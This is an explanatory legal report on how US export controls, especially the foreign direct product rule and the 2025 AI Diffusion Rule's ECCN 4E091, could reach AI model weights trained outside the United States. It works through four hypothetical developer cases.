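# Extraterritorial Export Controls on AI Model Weights

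## Model weights, export law and four example models

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of the country. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how the United States extended its controls from weapons to commercial goods during the Second World War. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them to limit Chinese companies' access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Applying the same controls to trained models raises a problem because companies in France, China, Canada and elsewhere also train models, and a model trained abroad is not exported from the United States. To restrict such a model, the US government has to claim authority over what people do in other countries, which lawyers call extraterritorial jurisdiction.

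The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In January 2025 BIS created the only export classification ever written for model weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, formally removed the classification and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

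On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence (SI)", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). BIS (2026) therefore referred to SI chips and servers when it announced the November rule. The rule covers ordinary AI hardware, although "superintelligence" in the industry usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that SI takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, and that older statutes and regulations keep the old word until someone amends them. The order also asks for a proposed new definition, so the scope could still change. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found some agencies still writing "AI".

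### Weights and openness

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network data, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the developer saves them to a file. The software that runs the network is short by comparison and much of it is common knowledge, so most of the value is in the file.

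That file is expensive to make but cheap to copy. A training run might take 2×10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre chip of a few years ago, would need about 16,000 years to finish it, and 50,000 such chips working together would need almost four months. If the resulting model has 500 billion weights at two bytes each, the file takes up one terabyte. An exact copy can be carried on a portable drive or sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and the original stays where it was.

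Nobody inspects transfers of model weights the way customs officers can inspect and stop a shipment of chips. Once a copy of the weights gets out, it can't be recalled, and whoever holds it can run the model without the developer's knowledge or train it further to add skills or remove safeguards.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights file on servers it controls and sells access, typically through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. The developer can refuse a customer or cut one off. It may also license a copy to a single buyer that wants its data to stay in-house, while keeping the model closed to everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for the public to download, though many such developers keep their training data and code private. Openness also matters legally because the EAR generally exclude information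 that its owner has published without restricting further distribution.

Export lawyers also distinguish between a model, its weights, and access to it. ECCN 4E091 covered weights, specifically the "parameters" of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to an alert on the legal news site JD Supra. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and sent the developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel because the department treated the model itself as the controlled item and giving someone access as an export.

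One difficulty with the letter is its use of the word "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. As Mayer Brown points out, the letter did not identify the other item. The EAR's definition lists "models" among its examples, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI. Before the letter, the government had shown little interest in controls of this kind. Cremean describes a regime aimed mostly at hardware, with a few narrow software controls that apply only to closed-weight AI.

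### The order of analysis under the EAR

BIS sets out the order in which an exporter works through the EAR in Part 732 of the regulations. The exporter first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR at all. If it is, the outcome depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

BIS's *Part 734* defines what is subject to the EAR. This includes everything physically in the United States, even goods only passing through, and everything of US origin, wherever it is. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item is also subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones, but for some sensitive items any amount is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item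 can also be subject to the EAR because US technology, software or equipment helped to make it. Published information, the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, and items under another agency's exclusive control are not subject to the EAR.

If neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under these regulations. If either is, BIS has jurisdiction, but that alone does not mean anyone needs a licence.

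The exporter then classifies the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In "4E091", the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99. Exporters classify their own items and are responsible for errors, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

The next step is to check the destination. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and a table called the Country Chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. The chart does not apply to EAR99 items.

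The checks on end user and end use still apply, as they do to every item subject to the EAR. Under BIS's *Part 736*, they can block a sale that the chart would have allowed. The buyer may be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that nobody may supply without a licence, or the exporter may know that the buyer plans a forbidden use. Under the November rule, an exporter of advanced chips also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

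When an export requires a licence, the exporter checks for an applicable licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Exceptions mostly lift requirements that arise from the item and its destination, and seldom help when the user or use is forbidden. If no exception applies, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a licence.

BIS states that a person may export without a licence "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement". For example, a US laboratory might want to send closed weights to a hospital in Chile in December 2026. The file is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. With ECCN 4E091 gone, and assuming that no other entry fits, the file is EAR99 and the Country Chart does not apply. The laboratory can send it without a licence if the hospital is on no restricted list and plans no prohibited use. BIS can still impose a licence requirement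 through an is-informed letter, like the one it sent Anthropic in June, which tells one company that it needs a licence for named transactions.

How US export law treats a model trained abroad depends almost entirely on the threshold question of whether the law covers its weights at all. The laboratory settled that question in one sentence because its file was in the United States. A developer in Stockholm or Shanghai may have to trace where its chips came from before it can answer.

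### Export, reexport, transfer and release

Licenses under the EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which BIS defines broadly. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so sending a file counts. A reexport takes an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, for instance when a company copies US weights from a server in Ireland to one in India. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The law treats an item routed through a third country as going to its final destination.

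A fourth kind of movement, the "deemed export", crosses no border. It occurs when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and it counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A release can happen through a conversation or an inspection that reveals the technology. An AI company could in principle need licences for its own foreign engineers.

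The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights do not fit neatly into these categories because they are neither human-readable instructions nor a program in the usual sense. ECCN 4E091 classified them as technology, but its removal left their classification unsettled again.

Giving someone the password or key to a file can require the same authorisation as giving them its contents, if the sender knows that this will lead to an unlicensed release. Storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end, to a specified standard, and does not intentionally keep it in an arms-embargoed country. A US developer can therefore store a backup of its weights in Ireland, encrypted in this way, without exporting them.

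BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the United States as an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Historically, letting foreigners use hosted software did not count as an export if they received no code, but the letter to Anthropic put that position in doubt.

### The item, the person and the money

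A state that wants to govern conduct outside its borders needs some link to it, and US law uses three.

In most of the EAR, US jurisdiction depends on the item. It follows the item abroad, so it binds foreigners as well. A Swedish company with no American staff, owners or customers still needs BIS's permission to send certain US-origin goods on to a third country. The Entity List also depends on the item, although it names parties. It restricts supplying those parties with items subject to the EAR, so listing a buyer doesn't restrict the sale of an item with no US connection.

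Some US export controls apply to Americans even when they are abroad. Under General Prohibition Seven, in BIS's *Part 736*, a US person may not knowingly support certain activities without a licence, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. These activities concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in named countries. "US person" covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised in the United States, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. "Support" includes shipping, servicing and negotiating a contract.

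Money is the link to the United States for rules that the Treasury Department administers. Sanctions can cut a foreign company off from American banks and business partners, and outbound investment rules limit what American investors may put into certain foreign developers. According to Cremean's comparison of the regimes, sanctions apply based on the parties to a deal, while the EAR apply based on the goods. The distinction is not absolute, because the EAR's General Prohibition Seven lists financing among the forms of support it forbids, so it can apply to an American banker who never handles an item.

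None of these links replaces local law. A company that complies with the EAR must still obey its own government, and BIS notes that obeying that government does not excuse the company from the EAR.

### Four example models

Four invented models make it possible to compare the legal tools on the same facts.

| | Developer | Training | Chips | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | French company | In Sweden, 2×10^26 operations | US-designed | Closed; the company sells a copy to an Indian bank |
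| Case B | Chinese company | In Malaysia, on rented chips | US-designed | Published |
| Case C | Chinese company | In China | Chinese-made | Published |
| Case D | Canadian company | Further training of a US company's published weights | Not specified | Closed |

The four examples do not specify who works for the companies or who has invested in them. Any of the companies could employ an American engineer or have an American fund as a shareholder, and either could create a link to the United States, through the person or the money.

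Case A is a commercial sale involving an ally. The training run is twice the size at which ECCN 4E091 applied. The file goes from Sweden to India without passing through the United States, and neither buyer nor seller is American. The stated US connection is the design of the chips.

Case B has close parallels in real business. McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that Chinese companies could use advanced American chips remotely despite the limits on physical sales to China. Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling them such access. In response, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, except for qualifying US-headquartered buyers, in addition to its new control on data centres. These rules concern chips, but Case B also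 involves the finished weights, which anyone can download.

Case C takes away the American chips and the foreign data centre. Everything up to publication happens inside China, on Chinese hardware.

In Case D, the American contribution is the model itself. A US company paid for the original training and released the weights for free. The Canadian company downloads them, trains them further on its own data, and keeps the new weights private. The new weights are derived from the American ones but no longer match anything the US company published.

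## How the foreign direct product rule reaches goods made abroad

Neither side of the sale in Case A is American, but the French company trained its model on US-designed chips. BIS claims authority over many foreign-made goods because of connections like that one. It does so under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), a family of about a dozen rules in section 734.9 of the EAR. BIS has mostly applied these rules to hardware, so it helps to see how they work on a chip before asking whether they could cover a weights file.

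### Product scope and destination scope

Each foreign direct product rule has two parts, and an item has to satisfy both. The first, the product scope, concerns how the item was made and, in many versions, what it is. The second concerns where the item is going, what the recipient will use it for, or who is involved in the deal. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives two ways an item can meet the product scope's test for how it was made.

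One way a foreign-made good can come under the rule is as the "direct product" of listed technology or software. BIS defines this as the "immediate product", including processes and services, that comes directly from using the technology or software. If a company in Seoul follows a listed American process to make a component, the component is a direct product.

The rule also covers an item made outside the United States if the plant that makes it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS (2022) treats equipment involved in any production stage as essential, and the stages in BIS's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions* run from product engineering to quality assurance. One inspection machine among hundreds can therefore meet the condition,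 even if it comes from outside the United States, provided that its maker used listed US technology.

Unlike the FDPR, which depends on how an item was made, the de minimis rule depends on what the item contains. Suppose a Korean company builds an ordinary server worth $10,000 with $2,000 of controlled US parts. The US share is 20 per cent, so the server is outside the EAR if it is going to India, where the limit is 25 per cent, but subject to them if it is going to Iran, where the limit is 10 per cent. If the company replaces the US parts with Korean ones, the de minimis rule gives BIS no authority over either sale, but the FDPR still might, because it has no percentage threshold.

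BIS can also remove the allowance. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the data-centre control in the November rule, a covered US-origin chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

The de minimis rule does not reach the weights in Case A or Case D, the two cases where it might seem to apply. It counts US parts only towards the value of a foreign commodity, US software only towards foreign software, and US technology only towards foreign technology. A chip is not part of the file it helped to compute, so the chips in Case A add no US content to the French weights. The Canadian weights in Case D derive from American ones, but only controlled US content counts, and no entry on the Commerce Control List now covers the published original.

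### How the rule grew

The oldest version still in force covers a fairly narrow set of goods. BIS's *Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010) clarified it when it was called simply "the direct product rule". It applies when the US technology is sensitive enough that BIS requires a written assurance from the recipient, the foreign item is under national security controls, and the destination is in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. A foreign manufacturer therefore cannot freely sell those countries controlled goods made with that technology. Global Compliance News' *BIS Issues Final Rule to Clarify, Reorganize and Correct* (2022) reports that BIS later renamed it the National Security rule and moved it, with the Huawei rule, into section 734.9.

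In May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the rule for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and revised it that August. The rule now covers a foreign item, even one that is not on the control list, if its maker used the listed technology or equipment and the seller knows that Huawei, or another company marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List, is a party to the transaction.

Small changes in wording have changed how many factories the Huawei rule covers. The May 2020 text applied to production equipment derived from "U.S.-origin" technology or software. BIS later removed "U.S.-origin", and National Law Review's *FDP Rules Alert* concluded that the removal might mean many more items needed a licence. The term was back in the text by April 2026.

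After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS applied the same method to whole countries. For goods going to Russia and Belarus, it expanded the qualifying US inputs to include every software and technology entry on the control list. A companion rule covers any item, listed or not, when a designated military end user is involved.

The advanced chip controls followed in October 2022, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. At first, the rule covered foreign-made chips only if they were bound for China or Macau, or for equipment going there. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended this to "any location worldwide". Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes the result as jurisdiction over these chips wherever they are made, provided the US production link exists. The November 2026 rule kept this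 worldwide scope.

The table sets out the versions that matter most here. In every row, the item must also pass one of the two production tests.

| Version | What the foreign-made item must be | Destination, use or party |
|---|---|---|
| National security | An item under national security controls | China, Russia and other listed countries |
| Entity List footnote 1 (2020) | Any item | Huawei or another footnote 1 company is involved |
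| Russia and Belarus (2022) | An item on the control list or on two supplementary lists | Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea |
| Russian and Belarusian military (2022) | Any item | A footnote 3 company is involved |
| Advanced computing (2022) | An advanced chip, a computer containing one, or technology for either | Worldwide since January 2025 |
| Supercomputer (2022) | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau |
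| Entity List footnote 4 (2022) | Any item | A footnote 4 company is involved |

In December 2024, BIS added two more versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment. They can apply to a foreign-made machine simply because it contains a chip from a factory that uses US-derived tools.

### A chip with no American parts

Suppose a company in Munich designs a data-centre chip with American software. A foundry in Taiwan manufactures the chip, which contains nothing American, but the foundry uses an inspection machine that a Japanese company built with listed US technology.

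The de minimis rule doesn't apply, because the chip has no US content. If the chip performs well enough to meet ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, it is the kind of product that the advanced computing rule covers.

The chip meets the plant test because of the foundry's inspection machine. The machine is equipment used in production, so it is a major component of the foundry. It is also the direct product of listed US technology, even though a Japanese company built it in Japan. The chip would meet the test even if the Munich engineers had used only European design software.

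Only chips bound for China and Macau used to meet the destination test, so a chip sold to a French data centre would have stayed outside the EAR. Any destination now meets the test, which makes the same chip subject to the EAR from the moment it leaves the foundry.

Even when the rule covers a product, whether the seller needs a licence depends partly on where the buyer is located and headquartered. If the buyer is a French company in Lyon with French owners, its location doesn't trigger a requirement. The seller does need a licence if the Lyon buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the requirement extends to buyers headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

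The German company may not know any of this about its own chip. It would have to learn which machines the foundry uses and whose technology went into them. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that an item would be subject to the EAR. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as a substitute for a company's other checks.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS applied the same reasoning to chips designed by Chinese companies. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers any chip that meets ECCN 3A090 and comes from a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples.

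BIS argues that Chinese companies probably designed these chips with US software or technology, or had them made on equipment derived from it. That would make the chips subject to the EAR, even if a factory in China made them. At least two transfers would then probably have required a licence: sending the design files to the factory, and sending the finished chips back to the designer. The involvement of a footnote 1 or footnote 4 company would also have required one. If nobody obtained the required licences, a violation of the EAR has already occurred.

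General Prohibition Ten then applies to everyone further down the supply chain. It forbids people to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item subject to the EAR if they know a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. By publishing its view, BIS made it hard for later users to deny that they knew of a violation. Its one exception is that it said it would not pursue companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

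Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that the guidance applies to non-US persons anywhere, even if their only American connection is the one BIS asserts under the FDPR. A company can rebut the presumption, but the firm expects that to be difficult in practice. In the inspection-machine example, a chipmaker would have to account for every relevant machine in the factory as well as its design software.

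Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) compares the guidance to earlier notices, from 2022 and 2023, in which BIS listed aircraft that had flown to Russia or Belarus and so warned the whole industry not to service them. The logic is the same, but the evidence is weaker for the chips, because flights are recorded, whereas BIS is inferring a chip's history from how the industry usually makes such chips. BIS therefore uses the terms "likely" and "high probability" in its guidance and does not claim to have traced any particular batch.

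This matters for Case C, in which a Chinese company trains a model in China on Chinese-made chips. If the chips are advanced enough, BIS would presume that they are subject to the EAR and that using them for training risks a violation, even though the case has no obvious American link. The possible violation lies in the company's use of the chips, which does not by itself make the resulting weights subject to the EAR.

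### Whether weights can be a direct product

BIS can claim jurisdiction over the weights themselves only if one of its foreign direct product rules covers them. The most obvious candidate, the advanced computing rule, now applies worldwide but covers only chips, computers and the technology for them. The National Security rule does not apply either, because no national security entry covers weights now that ECCN 4E091 is gone. The two rules for chipmaking equipment are limited to "commodities", a term that excludes software and technology.

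The remaining versions of the rule cover any item, but they depend on who is buying it or what it is for. In Case A the buyer is an Indian bank, so the rule does not reach the file unless the bank or someone else in the deal is a designated company, or the file is for one of the specified uses. If the French company sold its weights to Huawei instead, the end-user test would be met, and BIS's authority would depend on what the weights are and how the company produced them.

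The weights would first have to count as technology or software, and whether they do has been unsettled since BIS removed 4E091. The classification matters because the EAR exclude information that falls outside their definition of "technology".

Next, BIS would have to identify the technology or software that produced the weights. One candidate is the training code. If the French company wrote its own, that code is not American. If it used a free software framework published by a US company, the framework is generally not subject to the EAR and so cannot be a qualifying input. That leaves proprietary American software, such as the libraries a chip designer supplies with its chips.

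Such a library counts only if it falls under an entry listed in the particular rule. These entries come from the control list's categories for electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security, but they vary by rule. For example, encryption software under ECCN 5D002 is a qualifying input for footnote 4 companies but not for Huawei under footnote 1. Even if a library contains listed encryption code, it would be odd to call a trained model the immediate product of the encryption.

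A second candidate is the technology used to design and make the chips. US-designed chips may well be the direct product of listed US technology. But a developer who trains a model uses the chip and does not need its designs or manufacturing process. The chip is the immediate product of that technology, and the weights are at best a product of the chip. BIS seems to take the word "immediate" seriously in its Ascend guidance, which cites the direct-product test for a chip's design files but the plant test for shipping the finished chip.

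The plant test is therefore BIS's best argument, since it exists to cover this kind of gap. BIS would argue that a data centre is a plant, that its servers are equipment essential to producing the weights, and that the servers are the direct product of listed US technology. If all three claims hold, the weights are the product of a qualifying plant, like a chip from the Taiwanese foundry, even though the French developer never saw any American technology.

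The first claim is the weakest. Section 734.9 doesn't define "plant", but the stages of production that BIS lists, such as manufacture, assembly and inspection, describe a factory. Training resembles what the EAR call "development", which covers the stages before serial production, including design and prototype testing. BIS could reply that its list isn't exhaustive, since it begins with "such as", and that a data centre turns inputs into a valuable product much as a factory does.

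But that reply would also bring ordinary software under the EAR. Suppose a French company writes an accounting program on servers with US-designed chips and sells it to Huawei. If a server is part of a plant whenever it helps to produce a file, and the server was made with listed US technology, the accounting program is subject to the EAR too. So is almost any other software written on similar machines, because the plant test doesn't distinguish frontier models from other software. BIS might accept that result for a company like Huawei. Cremean argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports, so a broad reading might survive a challenge. Still, it is a strained reading of a test about plants and production equipment, and it would leave out every buyer that is not on a list or involved in a specified use.

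BIS also could not easily fill the gap with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Section 734.9 allows BIS to notify a company that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, but only "pursuant to" that section. This most naturally means that BIS can tell a company that one of the section's rules applies to its item, but the item must still satisfy that rule.

The general rules therefore probably do not cover the weights in Case A. With a different buyer, they would cover the weights only under a reading of the rules that could be disputed. In January 2025 BIS avoided these problems with a separate rule, section 734.9(l), which named weights as the product, treated controlled chips and computers as the plant, and applied to every destination.

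## The 2025 rule that claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad

The general rules on foreign-made goods probably do not cover the French company's weights in Case A, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered them expressly. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (90 FR 4544). Most of it concerns chips. Its weights provisions were ECCN 4E091, which set the classification, and section 734.9(l), which extended US jurisdiction to weights from outside the United States that met it.

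### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training, which means its weights. The operation count included initial training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. It did not include collecting and curating data.

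BIS also gave a formula for counting the training operations of a simple network. Each weight takes about two operations when the network processes a piece of data, and four more when the program calculates the correction. The total is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of data. A language model with 500 billion weights would reach 10^26 operations after processing about 33 trillion word fragments, called tokens.

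A developer can save a great deal of computing by training its model on text generated by a stronger model, so BIS counted some of the stronger model's computing in certain cases. If more than 10 per cent of a model's operations involved unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. Suppose a start-up spends 5×10^25 operations training its own model, a fifth of them on the output of a closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations. Its count is at least 2.5×10^26, so ECCN 4E091 covers its weights even though its own training run used half the threshold.

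BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it believed models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. It expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to build weapons or mount cyberattacks. It called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

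### The data centre as a plant

Section 734.9(l) had a product scope and a destination scope, like the other foreign direct product rules. The product scope covered weights that met ECCN 4E091 and came from a plant outside the United States, or a major component of one, if the plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and fell under one of the entries for advanced chips, servers and related equipment. The destination scope covered every country.

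This wording removed most of the difficulties with the ordinary plant test. BIS stated that chips and servers counted as major components, so it did not have to argue that a data centre resembles a factory. It also did not have to identify any American software in the model, because training on controlled chips was enough. The rule set no minimum share of controlled chips, so a model trained in a data centre that ran mostly on other hardware could apparently fall under US jurisdiction if the training run also used some controlled servers.

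The weights rule depended on another change BIS made in the same document, which extended the chip rule to every destination. Without that change, a US-designed chip made in Taiwan for a Swedish data centre could have been outside the EAR, and section 734.9(l) could not have covered weights trained on it.

A note to section 734.9(l) extended the rule to foreign-made weights that had been altered after training, such as by fine-tuning or quantisation. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, so a one-terabyte file that uses two bytes per weight shrinks to 250 gigabytes at half a byte each. The note prevented developers from avoiding the rule by training a model on controlled chips, altering it on other machines and treating the result as a new product. BIS explained that the rule would still apply if the later work was done on uncontrolled hardware.

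### Who could receive the weights

ECCN 4E091 required a licence for every export, reexport and in-country transfer, to every destination, but whether a company had to apply for one depended mainly on where the recipient was headquartered. BIS listed the United States and 18 other places it considered low-risk: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union, including France and Sweden. A recipient counted as headquartered in one of these places only if its ultimate parent company was also headquartered in one of them.

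| Recipient's headquarters | Recipient's location | Treatment of a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Listed place | Anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | No licence needed if the storage is secure enough |
| Listed place | Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere, including a listed place | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse |

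The permission in the first row was a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for these weights. BIS separately exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, so OpenAI or a French competitor would not have needed licences for its permanent foreign engineers.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, sets out the storage conditions for AIA, which companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet. A facility had to meet the US government's security standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server area could not have windows. The operator needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response.

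The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough for somebody to extract the whole file within six months could offer only a narrow API. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The operator had to vet its staff and keep out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

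These conditions applied to copies of the weights file. BIS placed no new restrictions on selling access to a model through an API, so a customer anywhere could query a model whose weights it could not lawfully receive.

BIS was also concerned about companies that rent out computing power. Its guidance to exporters lists "red flags", signs that a customer may be planning a violation, and the AI Diffusion Rule added a 28th. Red flag 28 applied to any provider that helped train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a company headquartered outside the listed places, because the customer would receive the weights and could easily send them home. The provider was expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

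National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the combined effect as a restriction on renting computing power to Chinese developers, which earlier chip rules had not covered. That is a fair account of the likely commercial result, since few cloud providers would want to take the risk. But the red flag was milder than a ban, because a provider could respond to it by making enquiries. BIS set a firmer limit by requiring data centres that bought advanced chips under AIA to certify that they would not, without permission, rent them out to train such models for companies headquartered or located outside the listed places.

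### How open releases raised the threshold

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights, however large the model. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that the benefits of open release, such as those to safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks "for now".

A second exclusion covered closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. To apply the exclusion, an exporter needed an estimate of how many training operations it would take to match the best published model's benchmark scores using the most efficient published methods. If the exporter had trained its model with fewer operations, ECCN 4E091 did not cover the weights. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or that estimate, whichever was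 higher.

Suppose the best open-weight model has a matching figure of 8×10^25. The threshold stays at 10^26, and the French model in Case A, at 2×10^26, is controlled. A Chinese company then releases a stronger open-weight model with a matching figure of 3×10^26. This raises the threshold above the French model's figure, so the French model is no longer controlled, even though neither it nor the regulations have changed. The publisher's nationality did not matter, so a Chinese developer could loosen an American export control by releasing an open-weight model.

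The matching figure could also be higher than the number of operations the open developer had used. If the Chinese company had found an efficient training method and kept it secret, it might have needed only 10^26 operations for a model that would take others 3×10^26. The threshold would still rise to 3×10^26, because the figure was based on published methods. If a training run was wasteful, the matching figure could be lower than the number of operations it used. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the threshold as floating upwards. Under BIS's rule, later improvements in training methods were not supposed to reduce the figure.

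To work out the figure, an exporter could rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published one. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model.

### Further training on a published model

In Case D, the Canadian company's closed weights derive from a published American model. BIS had to decide how much a developer could add to a published model before the result counted as a controlled model.

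The regulation allowed additional training of up to 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the matching figure for the best published model, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation earlier in the same document gives the fixed amount as 2×10^25, but an exporter would have had to follow the regulation. The Federal Register's record of the rule lists no correction (BIS, 2025).

Suppose the US company used 4×10^26 operations to train the original model. The Canadian company is considering two versions, one using 3×10^25 additional operations and the other 5×10^25. Both exceed the fixed allowance, so the answer depends on the matching figure.

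If the American model is the best published one and its developer trained it as efficiently as published methods allow, the matching figure is 4×10^26. The limit is a quarter of that, 10^26, and both versions fall well below it. The company could even do both rounds of training in succession, for a total of 8×10^25, and stay within the limit. If the original training run was inefficient, the matching figure is lower, and so is the limit.

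| Matching figure for the best published model | Additional training allowed | 3×10^25 added | 5×10^25 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | Controlled | Controlled |
| 1.6×10^26 | 4×10^25 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| 4×10^26 | 10^26 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The smaller version is outside the control once the matching figure reaches 1.2×10^26, and the larger one once it reaches 2×10^26. The Canadian company could not determine the matching figure from its own records, because it would need to know how efficiently someone else could have trained an American model.

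Even a version that exceeded the allowance would be subject to the EAR only if the Canadian company had trained it on controlled chips, which Case D does not specify. If it had, the company could still keep the weights on its own servers without a licence, because that involves no export or transfer. It could also send a copy to a British customer under AIA, but sending one to a Brazilian customer would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

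### The other three cases

The French sale in Case A fits the rule closely. The model is closed, and the company trained it in Sweden on US-designed chips, using 2×10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The weights would be subject to the EAR unless an open-weight release had already raised the threshold above that figure. The buyer is an Indian bank, and India is not on the list, so AIA would not apply and BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. The French company would probably lose the sale.

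It could instead have sold the bank access through an API, or kept a copy on its own servers in India if the facility there met the storage conditions. Neither would have suited a bank that wanted to hold the file itself. If the buyer had been the Indian branch of a British bank, AIA would have permitted the sale, subject to the same storage conditions.

In Case B, ECCN 4E091 does not apply once the Chinese company publishes the weights it trained in Malaysia. Until then the weights are closed, and if the training run was large enough, sending them to the company's engineers in Beijing for testing would be a reexport that needs a licence. BIS described the end of a rented training run as a transfer of the weights from the provider to the customer, so even the handover in Malaysia might have needed a licence.

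The company could perhaps have avoided all of this by publishing directly from the rented servers, because the conditions for approved data centres expressly exempted intentional publication. But those conditions also barred an approved data centre from training a model above the threshold for a Chinese company without permission, so the rule was much better suited to stopping the training than the release.

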